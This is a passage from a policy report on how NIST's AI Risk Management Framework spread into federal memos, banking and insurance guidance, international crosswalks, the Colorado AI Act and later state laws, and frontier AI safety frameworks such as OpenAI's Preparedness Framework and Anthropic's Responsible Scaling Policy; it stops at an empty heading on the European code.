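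M-24-10 encouraged agencies to use the AI RMF as one source of further good practice but didn't require it. The memo's own requirements, however, included some of NIST's content. For example, an agency had to monitor a benefits system whether or not its staff had read the AI RMF. Searching the memo for "NIST" would therefore miss some of NIST's influence.

In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo does not require agencies to use the AI RMF. It merges the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into a single "high-impact" one and drops the separate duties to look for algorithmic discrimination and to offer people a way to opt out. But agencies must still test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, maintain human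 oversight and offer some way to appeal. These practices outlasted the order that had tied them to NIST, though they are common enough that OMB could have found them elsewhere.

| Date | Step | Status of the AI RMF for agencies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | NIST publishes the framework | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Certain agencies must build on it; no general duty to use it |
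| March 2024 | M-24-10 | Encouraged, while some practices derived from it are required |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | The order's instructions lapse; the framework stays voluntary |
| April 2025 | M-25-21 | No duty to use it, but similar practices are required |

### The State Department's human rights profile

In July 2024 the State Department applied the framework to human rights, a subject far from NIST's usual work. Its Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights is a voluntary guide for governments, companies and civil society groups. The department kept the framework's four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and placed human rights practices under them, such as assessing a system's effect on rights, consulting the people it affects and giving victims a remedy. This was partly meant to explain human rights practice to engineers who know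 the four functions but may never have read a human rights treaty.

The two traditions treat risk differently, though. NIST lets an organization set its own tolerance and lists "accepting" a risk among the possible responses. International law does not allow a government to accept any amount of torture, and it limits when a government may restrict speech or privacy, however much risk the agency is willing to accept. A police force could go through all four functions for a face recognition system, record a high tolerance for wrongful stops, and still violate the rights of the people it wrongly stopped. The profile relies on human rights law to supply the limits that the framework lacks, so a reader who adopts only the four functions misses these important limits.

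The profile is now on the department's archived website from the Biden years. It was not binding while it was current, and when the administration changed it lost most of whatever influence the department's name had given it.

### The banking guidance of 2011

On April 4, 2011, about twelve years before NIST published its AI framework, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The guidance asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have people independent of the developers validate them. Validation involved checking that a model's theory made sense, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. The lender that compared predicted with actual defaults under Measure 2.5 was doing something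 bank examiners had long expected.

The 2011 text spread in several ways. The regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac issued its own model risk guidance in 2013. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the 2011 text in June 2017 with only technical changes, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In 2021 the three banking agencies explained how the text applied to systems for detecting money laundering. The Bank of England's 2023 principles define a model almost word for word as the American text does, except at the end, where they include more kinds of output.

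The 2011 definition applied to AI without being rewritten because it covered any method that used statistical or mathematical techniques to turn input data into quantitative estimates, as a machine-learning credit model does. Large language models fit the definition less well. Their output is often text, a bank that rents one from a vendor can't inspect it closely, and nobody can briefly explain why its design should produce sound answers about mortgages.

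All of this was formally guidance, but banks deal with the same examiners year after year, which is one of the conditions under which Parrillo found that companies treat guidance as compulsory. According to an opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, classed SR 11-7 as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That doesn't show that banks had a legal duty to comply, because the Act, which requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, defines "rule" broadly enough to include many guidance documents.

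The three agencies rescinded SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026, along with the 2021 statement on money laundering, and the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces SR 11-7 and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its definition of a model covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules.

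The agencies also tried to remove the pressure that had made the old guidance feel binding. According to the OCC, a bank will not face supervisory criticism for noncompliance. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that noncompliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. That qualification matters to a cautious bank because an examiner who finds losses from a badly tested model could still object to the losses and the testing together.

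The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of scope because they consider the technology new and quickly changing. This was a sensible way to avoid lock-in, since the old validation method didn't suit these systems, but it also left a gap. A contributor to American Banker approved of removing a framework that didn't fit but thought the danger was in not replacing it, because examiners would still ask questions.

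By June, regulators were asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state banking agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). The OCC then produced its own framework for examiners, mostly for generative and agentic systems, with 16 components grouped under six "pillars".

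One of those components extends model risk management, so it brings back part of the 2011 approach for the systems that regulators excluded in April. But the OCC ranks risk differently, telling examiners to give more weight to the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it than to how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that drafts internal memos. A definition of "model" that excludes fixed rules would have left out the simple agent.

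### From 72 subcategories to 230 control objectives

Two months before SR 11-7 ended, the Treasury released a version of the AI RMF for financial companies. The Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, developed it with NIST and more than 100 financial organizations. The Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, presents it as a contribution to the 2025 AI Action Plan, which also directed NIST to delete parts of the original framework. Companies don't have to use the financial version (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026).

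| Function | NIST subcategories | Financial control objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 81 |
| Map | 18 | 47 |
| Measure | 22 | 59 |
| Manage | 13 | 43 |
| Total | 72 | 230 |

The institute kept NIST's functions, categories and subcategories, with their numbers, and added a fourth level under them. KPMG, which contributed to the project, shows how this works for Govern 1.1 in *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026).

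| Level | Text |
|---|---|
| NIST subcategory, Govern 1.1 | "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented" |
| Control objective GV-1.1.1 | The organization identifies and monitors the laws, regulations, contracts and sector requirements that apply to it, builds them into its policies and operations, and keeps checking compliance as they change |
| Control objective GV-1.1.3 | The organization has procedures to confirm that its AI systems comply with the law, including audits and impact assessments |

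NIST describes results in terms like "understood," which are hard to audit, while the control objectives assign work that an auditor can check, for example by asking to see last year's impact assessments. For each objective, a separate reference guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence that they are effective. This helps a compliance officer at a small bank, who would otherwise have to come up with all of this.

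The institute also added a questionnaire that places a company in one of four stages of AI adoption. Only 21 objectives apply at the first stage, and all 230 apply at the last. The lender in the earlier example chose 16 subcategories for itself. Under the financial version, it might well be placed in the last stage, because its model uses sensitive data to make decisions central to its business. It would then have to consider all 230 objectives, but it could still decide that a 70 percent approval ratio for older applicants was good enough. The extra level makes the lender's paperwork more thorough, and the lender still sets its own risk tolerance.

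KPMG lists SR 11-7 among the main references for the new framework. The agencies withdrew that guidance in April, weeks after the framework's release. Because the institute kept NIST's numbering, its version would also become outdated if NIST renumbered Govern 3.

The institute is already trying to spread its version further. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, consulted on sound practices for AI, and the Cyber Risk Institute's *Response to Consultation* asked the board to cite the institute's framework next to NIST's. If the board agrees, an industry group's expansion of voluntary American guidance would appear in a document that financial regulators in many countries read. In *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler predicts that American state regulators will look to guidance like this to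 learn what good practice is. Law firms have an interest in saying so, because they sell advice on the 230 objectives, but the prediction fits how the 2011 guidance gained its force.

### Insurance

States regulate insurance in the United States, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. In December 2023 the association adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which each state's regulator can issue in its own name. More than 20 states and the District of Columbia had issued it by late 2025.

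The bulletin tells insurers that existing laws, such as those on unfair trade practices, apply to decisions they make with AI. It says the regulator expects insurers to have a written program for governing these systems, and it lists documents the regulator may request in an investigation. Insurers may base their programs on an outside framework, and the bulletin names the AI RMF as an example. Its definition of an AI system also follows NIST's, including the phrase "for a given set of objectives".

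The bulletin doesn't require insurers to use the NIST framework, but it gives the framework some indirect force. Examiners have the power to investigate an insurer's program, and the framework is an obvious starting point for an insurer that wants to show them a respectable one. The risk is that examiners rely too much on the framework's name. An insurer could present a binder with sections labeled Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and a busy examiner might accept it without looking further.

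### Crosswalks and translations

The framework has spread abroad mostly through translations and crosswalks, which are tables that match the provisions of one framework to those of another. A company that has done the work for one framework can use a crosswalk to see how much of it can be reused for the other.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists several crosswalks with partners in Singapore, Japan and South Korea, as well as tables for international standards. NIST also published a Japanese translation of the AI RMF in 2024. The translation makes the text more accessible to Japanese companies, but it isn't evidence that they use it.

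Japan's government issued its AI Guidelines for Business on April 19, 2024. A crosswalk comparing their terms with those of the NIST framework came out at the end of that month, and a second one comparing concepts followed in September. Japan's AI Safety Institute says the crosswalks are meant to confirm how the two documents relate (AISI Japan, 2024). The Japanese guidelines have separate appendices for developers, providers and business users of AI, whereas the NIST framework addresses any organization and arranges its advice by function. The second crosswalk has a column for similarities and differences, where some entries read "No differences noted". NIST warns in a footnote that this means only that the comparison found no major conceptual difference, and that other differences may exist.

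Because of their timing, these tables are limited evidence that other countries borrowed from the AI RMF. Japan had finished its guidelines before the first crosswalk appeared. Its drafters could have borrowed from the AI RMF earlier, but showing that would take evidence from the drafting process. Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a set of tests and process checks that companies can run on their own systems, in 2022, before NIST had finished the AI RMF. Similarities that date from 2022 could therefore come from drafts NIST had circulated, but not from the final text. Singapore and NIST published a crosswalk in October 2023, and Singapore supplied another, for the Generative AI Profile, in May 2025.

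The standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI. A company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets them. NIST offers no certification, which makes the crosswalk between the two attractive to companies that would like one audit to serve both purposes. The NIST website has a version based on the final draft of the standard. Its row for Govern 1.1 points to four provisions of the standard:

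| ISO provision matched with Govern 1.1 | Subject |
|---|---|
| 4.1 | The organization and the setting it works in |
| 6.2 | Goals for AI and plans for meeting them |
| B.2.2 | The organization's policy on AI |
| B.2.4 | Reviews of that policy |

None of the four ISO headings refers to law. The match with Govern 1.1 is still defensible, because an organization that studies its context under clause 4.1 should find the laws that apply to it. But one requirement has become four, each with other purposes, and a company that wrote an AI policy and reviewed it on schedule could check off most of the row without listing any statutes. GV-1.1.1, by contrast, was written to carry out Govern 1.1 and adds to it.

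Other rows match less closely. The crosswalk pairs Govern 3.1, which asks for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk, with a provision on human resources and another on assessing effects on individuals and groups, so a company could be certified with a skilled team whose members all have the same background. The crosswalk also contains errors, such as giving B.2.2 the title "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another. It is a useful guide to where to look, but it would be a poor basis for a legal claim that certification under the ISO standard amounts to following the AI RMF.

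Matching frameworks also has different consequences from adopting one. When the FDIC adopted SR 11-7, the banks it supervised had new expectations to meet, but the crosswalk that NIST and Japan published required nothing new of companies in either country. Each government can still revise its own document, even if that leaves the crosswalk out of date. The crosswalk mainly lowers costs, because a Japanese company selling in the United States can reuse its work. That may gradually draw the frameworks together, since rewriting one would make everyone's mapping out of date.

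### How many organizations use it, and does it help?

Nobody seems to know how many organizations use the AI RMF. No survey with a published sampling method appears to have settled the question, and the percentages on vendors' websites aren't a reliable substitute.

Suppose a company that sells compliance software surveys its email contacts, and 180 of the 300 who reply tick "we use or align with the NIST AI RMF". The company then announces that 60 percent of companies have adopted the framework. But people on a compliance vendor's mailing list are much more likely than most to have heard of NIST, and those who reply are probably even more interested in it. "Align with" could also mean anything from a full set of 72 records to one slide in a board presentation. As other websites repeat the 60 percent figure without mentioning the 300 replies, it becomes hard to find out who was surveyed.

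Organizations that honestly report following the framework may be wrong. KPMG observes that many organizations believe they follow its principles, but that gaps appear when they apply those principles to large language models. More than 100 financial organizations helped write their sector's version, but some of them may never use it.

NIST's cybersecurity framework had the same problem, even though it had been in use longer. In 2020, six years after its release, GAO reported that most of the nine federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure sectors had no method for determining how far companies in their sectors had adopted it, so they could hardly tell whether it had made anyone safer.

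No published study appears to test whether organizations that use the AI RMF cause less harm than similar organizations that don't. The framework may well help. It calls for inventories, tests and named people in charge, which could help a lender catch a bad model. But simply comparing users with nonusers would be misleading, because a company that voluntarily adopts a framework with 72 subcategories probably took risk more seriously to begin with.

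Insurance is a better place to study the effects of guidance, because states issued the model bulletin at different times and some haven't issued it. A researcher could compare complaints about claims and pricing before and after the bulletin, in states with and without it. This comparison would at least separate the bulletin's effect from the character of the companies. It would show less about the effect of NIST's framework, since an insurer can satisfy the bulletin without using the framework.

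## European categories and a NIST defense in US state law

The insurance bulletin leaves insurers free to ignore the NIST framework, but a law that Colorado passed in May 2024 required many companies to take it into account. The law also gave companies that followed the framework a possible defense if the state sued them, and it sorted AI systems by risk in a way that resembled European rules. The legislature voted to replace the law two years later, before the state had enforced any of it.

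### The European scheme

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI mostly by how it is used. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on uses it calls high-risk. For a third group it mainly requires disclosure, for example that a chatbot is a machine. It leaves most other software alone, apart from separate duties for general-purpose models.

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be part of a product that the EU already regulates for safety, such as a medical device or an elevator. Or it can have one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

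The Act divides duties between the provider, who builds the system, and the deployer, who uses it. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, check its training data, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider also needs a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. Some deployers, including public bodies and lenders that score people's credit, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

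These high-risk duties do not apply yet. Those for Annex III uses were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier, Cooley reports. The duties for Annex III systems now start on December 2, 2027, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, and those for AI in regulated products on August 2, 2028.

### What Colorado took from it

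Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) on May 17, 2024, four days before EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval. The law defined a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person, meaning one about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

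| Subject | EU AI Act | Colorado, 2024 | Probable source of Colorado's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | OECD wording | OECD wording | The OECD |
| Banned uses | Several | None | – |
| High-risk systems | Listed uses and some products | Systems behind decisions in eight areas | EU label, US civil-rights areas |
| Who has duties | Provider and deployer | Developer and deployer | Mixed |
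| Assessment | By the provider before sale; by some deployers before use | By the deployer, at least once a year | Mixed |
| Harm addressed | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Discrimination | US civil-rights law |
| Standard of conduct | Detailed requirements | Reasonable care | US negligence law |
| Chatbots | Disclose unless obvious | Disclose unless obvious | EU |
| Enforcement | National authorities, with fines | State attorney general | US consumer law |

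Some of Colorado's wording is too close to the EU Act's to be a coincidence. Colorado exempted systems that perform a "narrow procedural task", and systems that detect "decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns" without replacing a human assessment. Both exemptions appear in nearly the same words in Article 6 of the EU Act. The EU Act has two more exemptions and withdraws all four from any system that profiles people, a safeguard that Colorado left out.

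Colorado's research exemption covers work done before a system is "placed on the market, deployed, or put into service", but not tests in real-world conditions. The EU Act has the same exemption with the same exclusion. "Placed on the market" is a term from European product law. Elsewhere, Colorado's law uses the usual American wording and refers to companies that sell, lease or license a system.

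A third passage shows how copying can go wrong. Under the EU Act, a system that keeps learning after its sale doesn't need a new conformity assessment for changes the provider planned at the first one and recorded in the technical documentation. Colorado has no conformity assessments, so its drafters substituted the impact assessment, which the deployer carries out. The exemption therefore covered changes the deployer had planned. A lender that buys a credit model is unlikely to know how the model will learn, though the company that built it might.

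The main duty in the Colorado law drew on American negligence law. It was to use reasonable care, the test in a negligence suit, to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as age, race or disability. *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation* (Miller, 2024) also notes that Colorado did not address police use of AI, which the EU Act does.

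### How following the AI RMF would have helped

The law mentioned the AI RMF in two places. First, it required deployers to have a risk management program that was "reasonable considering" several factors, including the size of the company and the guidance in the latest version of the AI RMF, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, or another recognized framework at least as strict as the law. A company that met this requirement and the law's other duties for deployers would have been presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

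Second, the law created an affirmative defense. The company had to discover a violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing as NIST defines it, or internal review, and then cure it. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance" with both the latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework. For the risk management program, either of the two was enough.

Suppose the lender that set its approval-ratio limit at 70 percent isn't a bank. A retired applicant complains, and an internal review finds that the model unlawfully disadvantages older people. The lender has 90 days to tell the attorney general. If it fixes the model and the state sues anyway, it can use the defense, but it has to prove all three parts. It is unclear whether its 16 records amount to compliance with the AI RMF, because NIST lets organizations choose among the subcategories and does not certify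 anyone. The attorney general could have settled this by rule, but the law did not require one.

The defense would have worked only against the attorney general. If the retired applicant had sued under lending law, the lender could not have used it.

Colorado's law refers to the "latest version" of NIST's guidance, which also gives NIST some control over the law. If NIST deleted its passages on workforce diversity, the standard in Colorado would change without a vote by the state legislature. California's 2017 draft rule on driverless cars had the same weakness, because it relied on a federal letter that NHTSA then abolished.

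Under a separate provision, the law treated a bank as compliant if examiners supervised it under published guidance that imposed equivalent requirements. In April 2026, ten weeks before the law's start date, federal regulators replaced their model risk guidance and announced that they would not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow the new version. That would have made it hard to argue that the guidance imposed requirements.

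Rewarding companies for following NIST guidance predates the AI RMF. In 2018, Ohio gave companies an affirmative defense against some data-breach suits if their security program reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as NIST's for cybersecurity. Tennessee's 2023 privacy law included a similar provision based on NIST's privacy framework. Colorado's version was narrower than Ohio's because a company also had to find and fix the problem.

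### How the resemblance arose

In a discussion that Miller reports, the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said the thinking was always that "the EU is doing it, so we can do it". A working group of legislators from several states had heard presentations from EU officials, and its members wanted their laws to be compatible with Europe's. The EU's envoy in San Francisco, Gerard de Graaf, had a map of the 43 states with AI bills that year and told a California committee that the EU wanted to set the global standard.

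Senator James Maroney of Connecticut led the creation of the group, according to Pluribus News, and much of Colorado's text came through his bill. MultiState's *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2* describes the Colorado law as modeled on that bill, which passed Connecticut's Senate in 2024 but stalled under a veto threat. Maroney tried again in 2025 and promised to stay as close as possible to Colorado's law. The European wording may have entered through Connecticut's original bill or through Colorado's adaptation of it.

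The rival account traces the law to US civil-rights and privacy law. Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, supply most of the evidence. They work at the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group that helped convene the legislators. They trace the areas covered by "consequential decisions" to the sectors that US civil-rights laws cover. Colorado's exceptions for self-testing, for efforts to increase diversity and for private clubs match a model bill from the Lawyers' Committee, a civil-rights group. The "substantial factor" test first appeared in Connecticut.

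Even some features that look European have American precedents. In early 2023, a California bill, AB 331, proposed duties for "developers" and "deployers", including impact assessments, while the official EU drafts still called the deployer a "user". Colorado's phrase "legal or similarly significant effect" was also already common in state privacy laws, but their drafters had taken it from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016.

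Both accounts are partly right. The label "high-risk" and several exemptions came from the EU, but the duty itself came from American law. Dolowitz and Marsh would call this "combination." Rodriguez's remark also suggests that the European example helped politically by making a first-in-the-nation law look less reckless.

### The repeal

Polis signed the law "with reservations" and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it, the National Law Review reported. He also invited Congress to replace it with a national scheme. Rodriguez worked with industry and civil groups on a clean-up bill in 2025, but it failed. In an August 2025 special session, legislators postponed the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and by March 2026 a working group had drafted a replacement (Cooley, 2026).

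Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued. It argued that the law would force developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, 2026, claiming that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintentional differences in impact while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. These objections were to the American parts of the law. The diversity exception, which both xAI and the department singled out, came from the Lawyers' Committee's model bill.

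A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the lawsuit could delay it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not move the old law's start date, so on a plain reading the 2024 duties have been in effect since June 30. Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that the state would not enforce them over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

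| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-risk" systems that are a substantial factor in a decision | Automated technology that "materially influences" a decision |
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management program | Required, with the AI RMF as a reference | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | At least once a year | Dropped |
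| Defense based on the AI RMF | Yes | Dropped; companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation |
| Public statement about systems | Required | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the state | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Telling people they are talking to an AI | Required | Dropped |
| Legal services | Covered | Not covered |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Required | Required, in shorter form |
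| Notice, explanation and correction of data | Required | Required |
| Human review of a bad outcome | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Fault in discrimination suits | Not addressed | Divided between developer and deployer |

Under the new law, a retired applicant who is refused a loan will learn that a model played a part, and can correct a wrong income figure and ask for a person to review the decision. But the law will not require the lender to check whether retired people as a group do worse. That check found the problem with "months in current job", and a single applicant cannot do it.

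### Is California now the model?

The law firm Kelley Drye sees Colorado shifting from a regime aligned with the EU AI Act to one similar to California's recent privacy rules on automated decisions. The wording of the definitions supports this. California's rules define automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal information and "uses computation" to replace or substantially replace human decisions, and Colorado's new definition starts almost identically. Both states also require companies to give people notice and information about how they used such a system, and both sets of duties apply from January 1, 2027.

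The two states' rules are less alike in substance. California lets people opt out of automated decisions in many cases and requires companies to carry out risk assessments. Colorado's new law does neither, but it applies to more systems because it can cover a score that only influences a human decision. California's privacy agency also started with a broad test, which covered technology that "facilitates" human decisions, but later narrowed it. Colorado seems to have taken California's vocabulary and some of its consumer rights without the assessments.

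Colorado also kept several parts of the law it repealed, including the concept of a consequential decision, the split between developer and deployer, and the exemption for "narrow procedural tasks."

### Virginia, Texas and other states

Rice and colleagues cite an April 18, 2024, forum for state legislators that brought together Rodriguez, Maroney, Delegate Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and Representative Giovanni Capriglione of Texas. All four sponsored similar bills.

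Maldonado's HB 2094 passed the Virginia legislature in early 2025. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, but it covered fewer systems than Colorado's law because the AI's output had to be the principal basis for a decision. Systems that conformed to the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 would have been presumed to meet the bill's related requirements. The EU Act grants the same kind of presumption to companies that follow official European standards tailored to the Act, whereas Virginia would have extended it to a voluntary American framework. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill in March 2025, arguing that it would burden start-ups and that existing law already protected people.

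Capriglione's first draft, HB 1709, resembled Colorado's law but would also have covered distributors, meaning those who sell AI systems, as MultiState's *AI Policy Defined* notes. HB 149, which Texas enacted in June 2025, instead prohibits certain conduct, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to incite people to harm themselves, and bans social scoring by government bodies. It has no high-risk tier, duty of reasonable care or impact assessments. Colorado, by contrast, copied the EU's high-risk tier but none of its bans. The ban on social scoring is one of the best-known prohibitions in the EU Act, though the Texas law doesn't cite the Act as its source.

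Texas kept a defense connected to NIST. A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. The choice of profile is strange for a law that covers every kind of AI, since advice on confabulation is of little relevance to a credit model that only produces scores. A lender using such a model would probably cite the main AI RMF as its recognized framework.

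Two more laws from 2025 cite the framework without creating a defense. Montana's Right to Compute Act mostly limits what the state may regulate, but it also requires deployers whose AI controls critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. The policy must consider the latest AI RMF or a similar standard, much as Colorado's program did. Texas's SB 1964 requires the state's technology department to align a code of ethics for government AI with "AI RMF 1.0". Because the law names that version, it would still refer to the old text after a NIST revision until the legislature amended it.

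Connecticut finally passed an AI law in May 2026. According to Mondaq, its rules on automated employment decisions impose duties on developers and employers and keep the "substantial factor" test that Colorado had just abandoned.

### The arguments over the Colorado approach

Critics complained first about cost. Thierer (2025) argued in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2* that Connecticut's version would discourage competition and investment, and Polis worried about small start-ups. Colorado exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the program and the assessments, but it did not exempt small developers. The state never enforced the law, so nobody could measure its cost.

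The complaint about vagueness was better founded. A "substantial factor" was anything an AI generated that assisted a decision and could change its outcome, which might include a résumé summary that a recruiter glanced at. Rice and colleagues report that industry found this compromise unclear, while civil-rights groups feared that it left people unprotected.

New York City's law on hiring tools shows that both worries were reasonable. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs do. Researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers may have been unsure what the law covered or found it easy to avoid.

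Critics also objected that states were importing European categories without European institutions. The EU has bodies that write detailed standards, authorities in each country to supervise companies, and an AI Office in Brussels. It still had to postpone its high-risk duties, partly because the standards weren't ready. Colorado gave the job to its attorney general, and SB 24-205 contained no money for it. The lighter 2026 law provides $46,190 and assumes the state will need two-fifths of an additional full-time position. This objection is the strongest, since a duty of "reasonable care" depends on someone explaining what care is reasonable.

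Supporters answered that individuals can't protect themselves from unfair decisions on their own. A rejected applicant rarely knows that a model was involved and can't see how it treated everyone else, while the company has the data to check. The privacy group EPIC added in its *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025) that such a law could protect residents' rights and still encourage innovation. Colorado's 2026 law partly addresses this concern. Besides granting the new consumer rights, it voids contract terms that would let a developer or deployer pass on liability for its own discrimination.

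They also hoped for one vocabulary across states. In 2024, 62 lawmakers from 32 states signed an open letter calling for action, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats, and the working group planned to publish model bills by the start of 2025. By April 2025, the group had paused, according to Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills* (2025). The states did end up sharing terms such as "developer" and "deployer", but they never agreed on how much an AI must contribute to a decision before the law applies, so an employer using one résumé tool in Colorado and Connecticut will have to apply two tests.

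### Was it the Brussels effect?

The Brussels effect explains little of this, because it depends on companies that already comply with EU rules. In 2024 no company had to meet the EU's high-risk duties, which had not yet taken effect, and industry mostly opposed the state bills. The European wording came through state legislators, who heard from EU officials eager to see it copied. This is closer to what diffusion researchers call emulation or learning. Colorado first postponed its law in August 2025, three months before the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, so it wasn't following Europe's retreat either.

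The GDPR fits the theory better. It has applied since 2018, and many large American companies had already paid to comply with it by the time Virginia and Colorado passed general privacy laws in 2021. Its phrase about "legal or similarly significant" effects is still in both states' privacy statutes, and in Connecticut's.

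## Safety frameworks for frontier AI: from company policies to the EU code and state laws

Colorado did not borrow the EU AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. The detailed European text on the riskiest of those models takes its main idea from a company. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy that tied each model's safeguards to the dangerous things the model could do. By January 2026, versions of that idea had become an international pledge, a European code and a legal duty in California.

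Such a document is a frontier safety framework, a developer's written policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models reach.

### How a framework works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company rewrote in April 2025, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic relevant training create a known threat. OpenAI compares that help with what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021, so a model doesn't reach the threshold just by repeating what a search engine would have found that year.

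OpenAI first runs automated tests that are easy to repeat often. If a model does well on them, specialists examine it more closely, for instance by trying to get useful laboratory advice out of it. An internal group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

Once a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it, such as filters that block dangerous answers. It also needs strong security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The upper threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI has committed to halting further development at that point until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough.

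The tests rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, since nobody can let novices try to make a pathogen. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The framework left this cautious choice to the company.

OpenAI also allows itself to relax the requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it would have to stay more protective than the rival.

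### Anthropic's policy and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of these frameworks and the template for frontier AI, drew partly on agency guidance. Anthropic loosely modeled its "AI Safety Levels" on the biosafety levels for laboratories, which require stricter containment for more dangerous germs. Two American health agencies set out those levels in a 1984 manual. The manual is not binding by itself, but many laboratories must follow it as a condition of their research grants.

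Anthropic put its 2023 models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or show some ability to act autonomously. The company promised to test for these abilities as it trained larger models and to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI published a first version of its framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

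The British government picked up the idea within weeks. In October 2023 it published a list of nine practices for frontier developers, with "responsible capability scaling" at the top. On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea co-hosted, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signers included American, Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati developers, and each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

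The Seoul text kept all four parts of the company policies: thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and a condition for stopping. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But the text dropped Anthropic's numbered levels and let each company set its own thresholds, with input from trusted outsiders such as its home government "as appropriate". The commitments had no enforcement mechanism. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped develop the idea of scaling policies, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025.

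### The European code

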